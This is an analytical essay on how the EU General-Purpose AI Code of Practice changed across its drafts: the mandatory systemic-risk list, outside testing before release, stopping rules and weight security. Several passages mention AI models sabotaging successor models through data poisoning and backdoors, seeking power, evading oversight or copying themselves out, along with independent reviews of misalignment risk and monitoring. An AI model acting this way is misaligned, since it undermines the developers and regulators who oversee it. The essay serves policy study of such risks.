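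The Act names fundamental rights in its condition about impact, but a risk to those rights can meet that condition and still fail the one about capabilities. The negotiators' point about severity doesn't show that such a risk meets the capabilities condition.

Their case is stronger on how a model comes under these rules. The Commission can designate a model because its impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models, even if its capabilities are not. If only risks from the most advanced capabilities counted, the developer of such a model would have few systemic risks to assess, and the Commission would have little reason to designate it. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues gave the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's account, R1 fell below the Act's computing threshold, but the AI Office could designate it on other grounds, such as its number of users.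 Under the third draft, DeepSeek could then have signed the Code without serious work on bias or privacy.

Recital 110 of the Act also supports the rights groups' argument. It says systemic risks may include harmful bias and discrimination. Legislators took that wording almost entirely from the Hiroshima code of conduct, a set of international commitments for developers of advanced AI. A recital explains a law and creates no duty, but this one shows that legislators thought discrimination could meet the definition of systemic risk. It doesn't show that discrimination must always be on the list. The same recital mentions major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors, and no draft made those mandatory either.

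The rights groups similarly cited Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which describes biased outputs and abuse material as well-established harms. But the report covers risks from general-purpose AI as a whole, whether or not they are specific to the most advanced capabilities.

CDT cited research finding that larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. If that holds for other groups, some discrimination gets worse as models improve, and a company can't dismiss it as an old problem. But under the final text, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. The text treats growth with capability as only a contributing characteristic, so a company could accept the research and still leave discrimination out.

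The definition seems to permit a mandatory entry for discrimination without requiring one. It doesn't support the assumption that discrimination is never specific to advanced capabilities. The final procedure, which requires each provider to examine the question, fits the wording better than the third draft did, provided that somebody checks the answers.

### Other laws and other companies

The chairs also said that some of the risks they had removed were serious but better addressed through the Act's own rules on AI systems (the finished products that companies build around models), the EU's data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

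CDT found gaps in each of these laws. The Act's strictest rules for AI systems cover only certain high-risk uses, so a product built on a very advanced model may fall outside them. Even for a high-risk product, the risk management duty covers only problems its developer can reasonably fix through design or technical information. If bias comes from the underlying model, the product's developer may be unable to do much about it. The separate duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights applies to public bodies but only some private ones.

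Data protection law covers personal data, but how it applies to models must be assessed case by case. The Digital Services Act's risk assessment rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many model providers run neither. The Digital Markets Act regulates designated "gatekeepers" but does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

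The definition of systemic risk makes no exception for harms that other laws also cover, so it gives no basis for the appeal to those laws. Hacking a hospital and building a nerve agent are already crimes, yet both risks stayed on the list. Avoiding duplicate work may still be sensible policy, but only if the other laws cover the risk, and CDT showed fairly convincingly that they do so only in part. Providers must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A provider that drops discrimination at the third step may therefore have to report a harm it never fully assessed.

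A related argument is that a model provider controls only some of the causes of these risks. For example, whether an automated hiring tool discriminates depends partly on the employer, who chooses the criteria and decides how much to rely on the result. According to the joint letter, one explanation for the third draft was that risks to fundamental rights and children arise more clearly in finished products, so the companies that make those products should deal with them.

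The second draft weakens this explanation. It included a test of whether providers could meaningfully assess a risk at their own level, and the chairs said this was one of the tests they had used to choose the listed risks, which included discrimination. They had also allowed for cases in which a provider could assess a risk but not reduce it. The third draft removed the test on the grounds that such practical considerations may change and depend on the company. Nothing in its notes suggests that discrimination had become harder to assess since December.

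The definition isn't limited to risks a provider can control either. It refers to harm that spreads along the value chain, which suggests a broader scope, and Article 55 covers risks from the "use" of a model as well as from its development. Providers also have information that nobody further down the chain has. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues recalled that researchers found child sexual abuse material in the training dataset LAION-5B only because the dataset was open. Most training data is not open, so usually only the provider can search it.

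According to the third draft's explainer, as quoted in the joint letter, the chairs also wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of the cited frameworks made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse content, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. Ease of compliance may have helped to win signatures, but it has no bearing on whether a risk is systemic. If the list were based on existing company practice, the companies would in effect be choosing which risks the regulator could ask about.

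### Are the catastrophic risks speculative?

Hugging Face agreed that the list followed the priorities of a few large developers, but complained that the catastrophic risks were too prominent. In December 2024, it called loss of control speculative and without a clear definition, biological and other weapons a remote concern, and manipulation too dependent on context to evaluate in a model. It considered cyber offence and discrimination better grounded, though it had doubts about measuring those too.

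The company wanted more attention to accidents from careless deployment. Its examples included a worldwide computer outage caused by faulty AI-written code, similar to the 2024 CrowdStrike software failure, and a model that wrongly assigns unemployment benefits. Such harms fit the Act's language on reach and spread along the value chain, and Recital 110 mentions critical sectors. These risks were never added to the mandatory list, but major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure are among the examples that signatories must draw on.

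By the third draft, the position had hardened. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) accepted cyber offence as a mandatory risk but said the other three posed "an impossible challenge" for open developers. It argued that large companies could produce test results loosely related to these risks, while small ones depended on shared methods that did not yet exist. It suggested moving the disputed risks to the optional list, at least until the first review in two years. Hugging Face was speaking for the developers on its platform. Although it was on the reported list for the provider workshops, the chairs turned down its request.

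Under the Act, a risk can qualify before it has caused any harm, and calling it remote is not enough to take it off the list. Article 3(65) includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects, and Article 3(2) defines risk by combining probability and severity, so an unlikely event can qualify if the harm would be enormous. Loss of control also meets the capability condition better than anything else on the list, since a weak model has little ability to resist its operators.

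On biological weapons, Hugging Face quoted a study that found no immediate risk from the language models available by early 2025. The study also called for more work on how future models might increase the danger. The Code applies to each new model, so this finding can't settle whether later ones pose a risk.

The lack of agreed test methods is a more serious objection, but it concerns how to assess a risk rather than whether the risk is systemic. The final text addresses it indirectly, by allowing simpler compliance for smaller companies and invoking the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. The new definition of loss of control also partly answers the complaint that the term was undefined.

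Hugging Face had a stronger case against listing manipulation. It saw no convincing evidence that state-of-the-art performance plays a major role in online misinformation, and it objected that developers could decide for themselves what "harmful" and "manipulation" meant. Weaker models can also write propaganda, and much of the damage depends on who distributes it. The same reasons supposedly counted against listing discrimination. If the chairs had applied the capability condition equally strictly to both, manipulation might have been removed too.

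Persuasion is a capability, something a model can become better at, whereas the second draft described discrimination as a risk from a model's "propensities", or tendencies. The Act's definition mentions only capabilities. But this difference can't fully explain which risks stayed on the list, because the entry for loss of control also includes tendencies, such as power-seeking.

### Rights groups and safety researchers

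The joint letter asked for rights risks to be added to the mandatory list, and the rights groups did not ask the chairs to remove any catastrophic risks. The letter's signatories included The Future Society and Pour Demain, which both work on the safety of advanced models. Some of the language set rights risks against catastrophic ones. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues stressed that harms to human rights are happening today and are not "theoretical or long-term existential risks", but they too asked only for additions to the list.

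The safety researchers' position shows mainly in the work of the chairs, since most chairs of the groups responsible for these rules came from safety research. The chairs kept cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control on the list through all four versions. In a closing statement alongside the final text, they called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition. They also wrote that they had drafted the rules assuming only about five to fifteen providers would have to follow them.

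This narrow focus is defensible because good evaluations take specialists and time, and a company that has to examine every possible social harm in depth may examine them all superficially. But the rights groups could reply that discrimination was one of only five mandatory risks in the second draft, so keeping it would hardly have overloaded companies.

The chairs also asked the Commission to state clearly, in its enforcement priorities, that the duties apply only to risks specific to "the frontier of capabilities". If it did, providers could more easily rule out discrimination and other rights risks at the third step. The final text would still require them to look for these risks, but the search would rarely lead to a full assessment.

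## What happened to outside testing of models before release?

The final Code still requires outside testing before release, but it weakens the first draft's requirement by adding two exceptions that let a provider skip the tests. However, it is much more specific about the access and time that testers should get. It also keeps most of what the first draft offered independent researchers who study models after release.

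### Why companies' own tests may not be enough

A company can test its own model and miss a dangerous ability. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside testers make this less likely because they bring different methods and can find gaps in the company's own tests. For example, a model may fail a test on making pathogens because it can't do the task, or only because it was trained to refuse. A tester who can use a version without refusal training, or read the model's written reasoning, is more likely to find out which.

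The other reason is trust, since outsiders who can repeat a company's tests make it harder for the company to publish only the most flattering runs. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part in the drafting, also argues in its comment on the final text, *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, that independent assessment builds wider trust in the results.

Deep access can reveal a model's size and design through some technical outputs, and it could let a dishonest evaluator use an unfiltered model for a cyberattack. Company staff also have to set up and supervise the access. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these problems with technical limits and with practices from other industries, such as temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements.

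### The duty in each draft

Measure 17 of the European Commission's first draft would have committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office or other third parties. The measure had no exemptions, but it did not define "sufficient", and its opening sentence included the words "as appropriate". The chairs asked participants when outside assessment would be unnecessary or counterproductive, and how the Code should allow for an immature industry. Under this wording, a provider could have argued for very little testing but would have struggled to justify skipping it entirely.

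The second draft, also from the European Commission, reversed the starting point. A provider needed outside assessors for a risk only if one of two conditions applied:

- It could not provide "sufficient evidence" that its model posed no additional risk compared with models already on the EU market.
- It lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself.

A company with a strong internal team could therefore have avoided outside testing by showing that its model was no more dangerous than a competitor's. If a company needed outside assessors but could not find any after a "good faith effort", it could rely on its own tests and explain why.

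The chairs said they were responding to conflicting requests. Providers feared that mandatory assessments would amount to official approval before release, while other participants still demanded the assessments. To reassure providers, the chairs specified that the results were due only when the model went on the market, and that providers could disagree with the assessors' recommendations.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* brought back the general rule that providers would need outside assessments for every systemic risk they had identified, however good their own staff were. A model was exempt if it was "safely derived" from an earlier one or "similarly safe" to a model already on the market. The provider also had to know enough about the comparison model's safety, which would normally rule out a competitor's closed model. The duty would start only on 2 November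 2025, because some participants said there were too few capable evaluators. Providers could also reject evaluators who would not protect trade secrets, even if that left nobody to do the assessment.

Appendix 3.5 of the final text, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model for each risk on the mandatory list and any other risk the provider has judged systemic. This does not apply if the model is similarly safe to a reference model, or if the provider fails to appoint evaluators despite searching early. The appendix has no grace period and no separate exemption for derived models.

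The text also entitles evaluators to the same resources as the company's own testing team. These include adequate computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The first draft had no comparable detail.

The scope of outside review also narrowed. The first draft suggested that outside experts might review the company's evidence and safety framework as well as test the model. The third draft still required outside "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", but the final appendix requires only model evaluations. Outsiders may therefore find that a model can help with a cyberattack but have no say in whether the company was right to call the risk acceptable.

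The second draft also listed independence from the provider among the assessors' qualifications and included a request for conflict of interest policies. Later drafts still described the assessors as independent but no longer listed independence as a qualification.

### How a model passes the "similarly safe" test

Under the final text, the provider applies the test separately to each risk. It needs a reference model, which can be one that has completed the Code's full risk assessment or any model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The provider must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

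1. The provider foresees no "materially different" way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks (standard tests that are quick to run), apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider may also disregard "minor increases" in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, such as a new tool or a weaker safeguard, could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

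Suppose a company released a model in March 2025 without any outside testing. A year later, the company has a cheaper version that scores one percentage point higher on a biology benchmark, where scores vary by two points between runs of the same model. The new version can also probe computer networks unattended for a day, which the old one could not.

The company can skip outside testing for biological weapons by arguing that the threat is the same, the difference in scores is negligible and nothing else important has changed. For cyberattacks, unattended probing creates a new way to cause harm, so the model fails the first condition and the company has to look for outside testers. If it starts looking early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone qualified, it may release the model without the outside test, but it must account for the extra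 uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The third draft would have been stricter with this model. Under that draft, a similarly safe model could have no "additional modalities, capabilities, or affordances", so the new ability to probe networks would have disqualified it for biological weapons too. The final test is more sensible in one respect, since a new hacking ability may have no bearing on biology. But it gives companies more room to argue, because words such as "minor" and "material" require judgement. The company makes that judgement first, though it must justify its use of the exemption to the AI Office.

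The reference model is a bigger weakness because the conditions don't require outsiders to have tested it. If it was on the market before July 2025, it need not have gone through the Code's assessment either. A later model that used the exemption could arguably become the reference for the next one, so small improvements might add up to a considerable change without an outside test. The Code limits this problem by requiring a safety margin when there is uncertainty. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped.

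### Did legislators reject mandatory testing?

Industry objected on legal grounds that the Code required more than the Act. The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, an industry blog post on the third draft, criticized "mandatory external assessments that were already explicitly rejected" in the negotiations over the Act. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German lobby register with no named author, cited Recital 114, which mentions both internal and external testing. It proposed that the Code encourage outside assessment without requiring it.

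The paper's proposal would only have encouraged outside assessment, and only if all three conditions were met: the model posed additional risks, the provider lacked internal expertise and qualified assessors were available. The second draft required outside assessment if either of the first two conditions was met. Under the paper's proposal, a large company with a good testing team would not even have been encouraged to seek outside assessment, however dangerous its new model was.

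The legal objection has some merit. If negotiators did reject a general duty, a code that may not go beyond the Act should not bring it back. But the recital qualifies testing with "as appropriate", which the chairs read as letting them say when outside testing was appropriate. Their reading seems reasonable, particularly because Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation and a company can decline to sign. According to the blog post, a code stricter than the law would also put signatories at a disadvantage. That is a practical reason to keep the duty modest, whatever its legal basis.

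According to the same lobby paper, few experts could assess these risks and nobody had yet established how to check whether their tests were valid. The chairs responded to the shortage with the grace period, and later kept the exemption for companies that searched for an evaluator and failed to find one. But the shortage is partly due to low demand, and a firm duty to use outside testers would probably have led more organisations to train them. The exemption reduces the pressure on companies to help with that training.

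Some industry objections concerned what evaluators would receive. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, another unsigned paper in the register, opposed promises of time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access. The chairs dropped the promise of non-restrictive access but kept the other three.

Civil society groups thought the chairs had already conceded too much. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, wrote in March 2025 that the third draft gave companies "significant space" to avoid outside assessment, and that such concessions would be unprecedented in other regulated industries. It asked for third-party assessment by default for all general-purpose models, including those without systemic risk. WITNESS also described internal expertise as grounds for an exemption, which was closer to the second draft. In the third, expertise only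 helped a company show that its model was similarly safe.

The similarly safe exemption mainly helps with cheaper versions and small updates, because a new flagship model usually scores higher than its predecessor on the tests that matter and so can't easily qualify. The exemption for failed searches is potentially wider, since it could apply to even the most capable model, depending on how strictly the AI Office judges a search. Still, the chairs kept outside testing as a default duty, while California's legislators removed independent audits from their AI safety law.

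### Access for researchers after release

The rules on research after release developed differently from those on testing before release. The first draft called for providers to enable "meaningful independent testing", again "as appropriate", for example by giving researchers access and promising not to retaliate against legitimate work. The chairs said few participants objected.

The second draft was more specific. It called for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. It suggested performance targets, including access within 30 days of a request and freedom to publish 60 days after notifying the company. It also encouraged bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws.

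After complaints about "non-restrictive" access, the third draft clarified that access through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model) was enough. But it required a research programme with free credits and access to model versions without certain safeguards. In most cases, companies could delay publication by at most 30 days.

The final text still gives an "adequate number" of evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It also adds access to the model's written reasoning, where available. The company may not take legal or technical action against evaluators over their tests or publications if they follow listed rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

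The duty to give access has a new exemption for similarly safe models. The company decides how many evaluators are adequate and selects them, but it must publish its selection criteria. This clause does not clearly protect a researcher who finds a flaw through an ordinary customer account, whereas the first draft referred to independent researchers in general. Partnership on AI welcomed the outside evaluation rules but wanted "robust safe harbor provisions" in a future version.

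On balance, the chairs kept the outside testing duty. It was vague at first but ended with specific terms, which outweigh the new exemption, at least for researchers whom the companies accept.

### What evaluators actually get

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' practices with the Code's testing rules. The table gives its findings, except for the time allowed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from Charnock and colleagues.

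| Company and model | Outside testers before release | Longest access | Publication of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Under a week | After company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Two to three weeks | Company approval needed for tests before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Several, not named | Three to five weeks | Google wrote the reports |
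| xAI, Grok-4 | Not named | Over five weeks | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state-affiliated academy | Not stated | No approval needed after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Only xAI clearly gave an evaluator more than twenty business days (four weeks), but it didn't name its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them what they found. Some of these models came out before the Code did, so the figures mostly describe the practice the Code was meant to improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an exception because Anthropic released it in September 2025, after the Act's duties had begun to apply.

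The list of GPT-5's testers weakens the claim that there are too few evaluators, but it also includes Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. The Code's requirement that outside testers be independent, which disappeared after the second draft, would have been useful here. OpenAI's outside tests also ended only after many of its own staff had begun using the model. The Code's outside testing rule does not prevent this, because its deadline is the model's release on the market.

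Companies also differed in how deeply they let outside evaluators examine their models. OpenAI and xAI let some evaluators use versions without refusal training, while Google let its evaluators query a model with its safety filters turned off but not look inside it. Charnock and colleagues complain that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without saying what this means in practice. They propose three levels, from querying a model to full access to its internal workings, with the deepest level for models much more capable than their predecessors.

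Outside access to Anthropic has since become much deeper. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, drew on unredacted drafts of the company's own risk assessment for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. The study became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

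Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get "employee-like access". The company said it could not publish all the relevant evidence, so it wanted outsiders to examine it and report their conclusions. It also said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, a standard that would rule out Microsoft as an evaluator of OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic could still require some redactions.

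A review published five days after the announcement used the older, more limited form of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report of August 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples in the internal report that were missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

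Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR saw more for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that material had been redacted. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

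These reviews go further than Appendix 3.5 in one way, because METR judged Anthropic's reasoning about risk as well as its models. But they depended on terms the company had agreed to, and no model's release had to wait for them. The Code requires providers to give the AI Office available reports from their outside testers, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A provider that negotiates strict confidentiality terms with its testers may therefore limit what both the regulator and the public see.

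## What happened to the rules on when a developer must stop?

The final Code has a firmer rule on stopping than the first draft. A company may go ahead with a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. But each company decides what "acceptable" means, and it no longer has to name in advance a level of risk it would refuse to accept. The checks during training, which could show that a company needs to stop, also became weaker.

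### From danger levels to a decision

Many safety researchers want developers to make "if-then" commitments, which tie a safeguard to a dangerous ability before any model has that ability. A company worried about cyberattacks might define three levels:

1. The model can explain known attacks.
2. The model can help a skilled criminal find and exploit new software flaws.
3. The model can attack a power grid without human help.

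The company decides that level 3 is intolerable without safeguards and works out which safeguards each level needs. If a new model reaches level 3, the company holds it back until the safeguards for that level work. The company should make these decisions before it spends heavily on a model, because afterwards it has a strong motive to judge the dangers acceptable.

The European Commission's first draft covered every step from classifying risks to deciding when to stop. Under Measure 9, companies would sort the sources of risk into "tiers of severity", including at least one tier that was intolerable without safeguards. Under Measure 12, they would match safeguards to the tiers and say where no adequate safeguard existed yet. Under Measure 14, they would describe the conditions for halting development, withdrawing a model or deleting it.

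This version was weaker than it looked, because a company that had halted work under conditions it had set itself could resume by presenting a cost-benefit analysis. The company could therefore call a risk intolerable and still accept it if the benefit was large enough.

The verdicts in the table compare the first draft with the final text, and mention the middle drafts where those were stricter.

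| Element | First draft | Second and third drafts | Final text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers of danger | For all identified sources of risk | Second: for every identified risk. Third: only for listed risks | Measurable tiers for listed risks, other criteria allowed elsewhere | Diluted for unlisted risks, **strengthened** for listed ones |
| A tier named as intolerable | Required | Required | Company explains how it judges acceptability | Diluted |
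| Safeguards for each tier | Described, with their limits | Described in more detail | High-level description | Diluted |
| Forecasts | When models will show warning signs | When models will reach each higher tier | When models will pass the highest tier reached so far | Diluted |
| Checks during training | At regular milestones | Third: milestones fixed before training, with a look ahead | Lighter tests at points the company chooses | Diluted |
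| Halting | Company writes its own conditions | Same, with steps for withdrawal | Company may proceed only if risks are acceptable | **Strengthened** |
| Deleting a model | One possible outcome | Absent | Absent | Dropped |
| Proceeding on a cost-benefit analysis | Allowed | Absent | Absent | Dropped, which **strengthened** the Code |
| Outside authorisation | Company says when it needs input or authorisation | Company says whether outsiders have input | Same | Diluted |
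| Safety margin | None | Added in the second draft | Required | **Strengthened** |
| Performance indicators | Planned | Examples in the second, none in the third | None | Dropped |
| Security of model weights | Proportionate, with no minimum | A named minimum standard | Minimum set of attackers, company adds others | **Strengthened**, but weaker than the third draft |

### Who decides what is acceptable

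The European Commission's second draft would have had all companies place their unacceptable risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale" where possible, and follow any AI Office guidance on which level was unacceptable.

The chairs removed the common scale from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* because it conflicted with the companies' freedom to define tiers differently. But they kept the unacceptable tier for listed risks and gave two examples of such a tier. The example for loss of control was a model that sabotages future models by poisoning their training data and planting backdoors (hidden ways in). The example for cyber offence was a model that fully automates attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state, at no more than the cost of human experts. The chairs did not endorse these tiers, but an outsider could at least check a model against them.

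The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the safety part of the final Code, no longer explicitly requires an unacceptable tier. For each listed risk, a company must define at least one tier that its model has not reached and justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The company in the example could therefore define level 3 but say that its decision at that level would depend on the safeguards available at the time. The AI Office could challenge that as a poor justification. The third draft would have required the company to say which level was unacceptable.

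The final wording bases tiers on capabilities, which makes them easier to compare than the mixture of harms, scenarios and probabilities that the earlier drafts allowed. It also requires the company to find the overall risk acceptable, so the company can't approve each risk separately and ignore their combined level.

### The duty not to proceed

The final text binds companies to their own criteria more strictly than any draft did. In the third draft, a company would use its criteria to "inform" the decision to proceed. Under the final text, it "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon won't be, it must reduce them and repeat the assessment before continuing. Where necessary, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

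The second draft dropped the cost-benefit route, although the chairs still encouraged companies to consider a model's benefits. A company can also still weigh benefits when it chooses its criteria. The second draft also replaced deletion with withdrawing a model and falling back on another one. This is enough to protect customers, but a withdrawn model still exists on the company's servers, where someone could steal it.

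The first draft mentioned authorisation by outside bodies such as the AI Office, but it only required companies to say when they would need it. In the second draft, the chairs made clear that companies did not have to give outsiders a say. They only had to disclose whether they did, which is still the rule.

The AI Office also learns of decisions later than it would have under the first draft, which required a company to send its risk report before making the decision it covered. Under the final text, the report is due by the time the model goes on the market, and a company acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore see the reasons for a release only when customers are already using the model.

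Hugging Face, like the safety researchers, supported greater openness about these decisions. It opposed much of the mandatory risk list but welcomed the third draft's rules on explaining how companies decide on a release.

### Checks during training and forecasts

A duty to stop development is useful only if the company looks for danger during development. The first draft called for evidence at regular milestones, for example at every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods). The second draft suggested milestones at every two- to fourfold increase and also called for a risk assessment before a company used a model internally.

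The third draft was the strictest. Companies would set milestones before training began, and these could include events such as giving the model internet access. At each milestone, they would assess whether the model might, before the next milestone, reach a tier for which they lacked adequate safeguards. If so, the safeguards would have to be ready first.

The final text requires only "lighter-touch" tests at "appropriate trigger points", which the company chooses and justifies. These tests need not meet the Code's quality rules for evaluations. The company must do a full assessment before putting the model on the market and again after certain major changes.

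A company's engineers might use a new model for four months before its release to write code for the company's own systems. The duty to stop covers this use, but the company may have run only light tests, which could miss the danger that would require it to stop. This gap is especially serious for loss of control, because a model could evade oversight or copy itself inside the company long before any customer has access to it.

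A short round of further training, or a new tool, can add a dangerous ability without using much computing power, which is a good reason not to rely on compute alone. That justifies the third draft's wider choice of milestones, but not the removal of the look ahead.

The deadline for the safety framework also moved. The second draft would have required a company to have the framework in place before its final training run. Now the company has until four weeks after it notifies the Commission that the model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or two weeks before release if that is earlier.

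Forecasts are meant to give companies time to build safeguards. The second draft would have required a company to estimate when it would reach each higher tier and to describe the signs it expected to see on the way. The chairs then limited forecasts to dangerous capabilities, because participants said outcomes such as widespread economic damage were harder to predict. The final text requires a company to estimate only when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have already reached, and to give the assumptions and uncertainties behind that estimate. A company at level 1 in the example must forecast level 2 but not level 3, so it may start too late on safeguards that take years to build.

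### Targets, reports and safety margins

The second draft included sample performance indicators with numerical targets. Large companies would have spent 10 per cent of their research hours on exploratory safety research. For the most dangerous tier, half of the evaluations would have had to be reproduced. Companies would also have spent 75 per cent as many engineering hours on drawing out a model's full abilities in those tests as on their largest project outside safety. Many other targets were 100 per cent, including the one for the share of risks with an unacceptable tier.

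The chairs removed all the indicators from the third draft, calling many of them "vulnerable to specification gaming". They meant that a company could hit the number without making its model safer, for instance by relabeling ordinary work as safety research or adding tests that were easy to reproduce. They also thought counting engineering hours didn't suit the size and structure of many providers.

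The chairs said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead. In the final text, a company must give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also compare the risk with and without safeguards, and state the conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. Samples are better evidence than percentages because they can show whether a model failed a task or merely refused it, but reading them takes expert staff, and they can't be checked in minutes as a percentage can.

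The third draft would have required companies to use their best efforts to measure progress towards each tier of the listed risks in numbers, but the final text lets them describe a risk as "moderate". The chairs also dropped a rule that the AI Office should receive the same report that the company used internally. Participants had warned that the rule might lead legal departments to insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could start it.

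Safety margins were a real addition, allowing for abilities that the tests missed and for improvements after release. If the example model scores just below level 3, the company may have to treat it as having reached that level. The second draft called for a "considerable" margin and the third for a "sufficiently wide" one, expressed in numbers where possible. The final text calls for an "appropriate" margin, with no preference for numbers, but the margin must also allow for users getting round the safeguards. The company chooses the size of the margin and must explain its choice to the AI Office.

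### Protecting the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards, so a decision not to release a model offers little protection if its weights are easy to steal.

The first draft called for security in proportion to the danger but set no minimum, and the chairs asked participants which standards should apply. The second draft set the minimum at SL3, a security level defined by the research organisation RAND. SL3 is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. The third draft kept this minimum and added a commitment to achieve higher levels as specified in its detailed measures. The chairs' sample tier for cyber offence required SL4, which they said did not exist yet, so a company that adopted that tier would have had to stop before reaching it.

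In the final text, each company sets its own "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers it plans to stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which is close to the old minimum in substance. But the final text drops the explicit step up to state-level security, and a company has to plan for state hackers only if it expects them.

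Other parts of the security rules changed in both directions:

- The earlier drafts also protected unreleased algorithmic insights. The final security rules concentrate on the weights, although a rival with the training methods could build a similar model without stealing them.
- Regular outside security reviews are necessary only if the company's own expertise is inadequate.
- A model is exempt if a more capable one is free to download. This is sensible, because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model.
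- Companies must now use measures such as isolated computing environments to stop a model from copying itself out, and check training data for tampering.

### Fixed thresholds or the company's judgement?

The best argument for fixed thresholds is that a company under commercial pressure should not decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. Aviation regulators don't let manufacturers set their own acceptable crash rates. Under the Code, two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions, and both would comply. A company whose new model is about to reach its highest risk tier can also change the tiers. It must record its reasons and send the AI Office the new framework within five business days, but it doesn't need approval.

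The best argument for discretion is that nobody knew where to put the thresholds. In the first draft, the chairs asked participants whether any standard or consensus was forming. Test scores also don't fully determine the danger, since a model that can help with pathogens is less dangerous behind a monitored service than as a free download. If the Code set a threshold too high, every company could release models up to that point and claim to have followed the rules. Mistakes could also last, because the Code would be reviewed every two years and the chairs wanted emergency updates in between only in very rare cases. Companies had already complained that the second draft would lock in safety practices that were still changing quickly.

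The argument for discretion is convincing against fixed numbers in 2025, but it doesn't justify dropping the unacceptable tier. A company can choose its own limit and still be required to state it beforehand. The chairs' reason for removing the common scale is also weak, because it shows that a common scale was incompatible with full flexibility but doesn't show that flexibility was better.

The second draft had a reasonable compromise, in which companies would set their own limits until the AI Office issued guidance on them. The office could still try this, because signatories accept that the final text must be interpreted in line with the office's guidance. It would need people who can judge the companies' reasoning, and the chairs urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

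### Did the Code ask for anything new?

Most of the chain already existed in company policies. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Companies had also already set intervals for testing during training. Anthropic promised in its first safety policy, from 2023, to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI promised in its policy to test at every doubling. The final Code sets no interval, so it is less demanding than those policies on this point.

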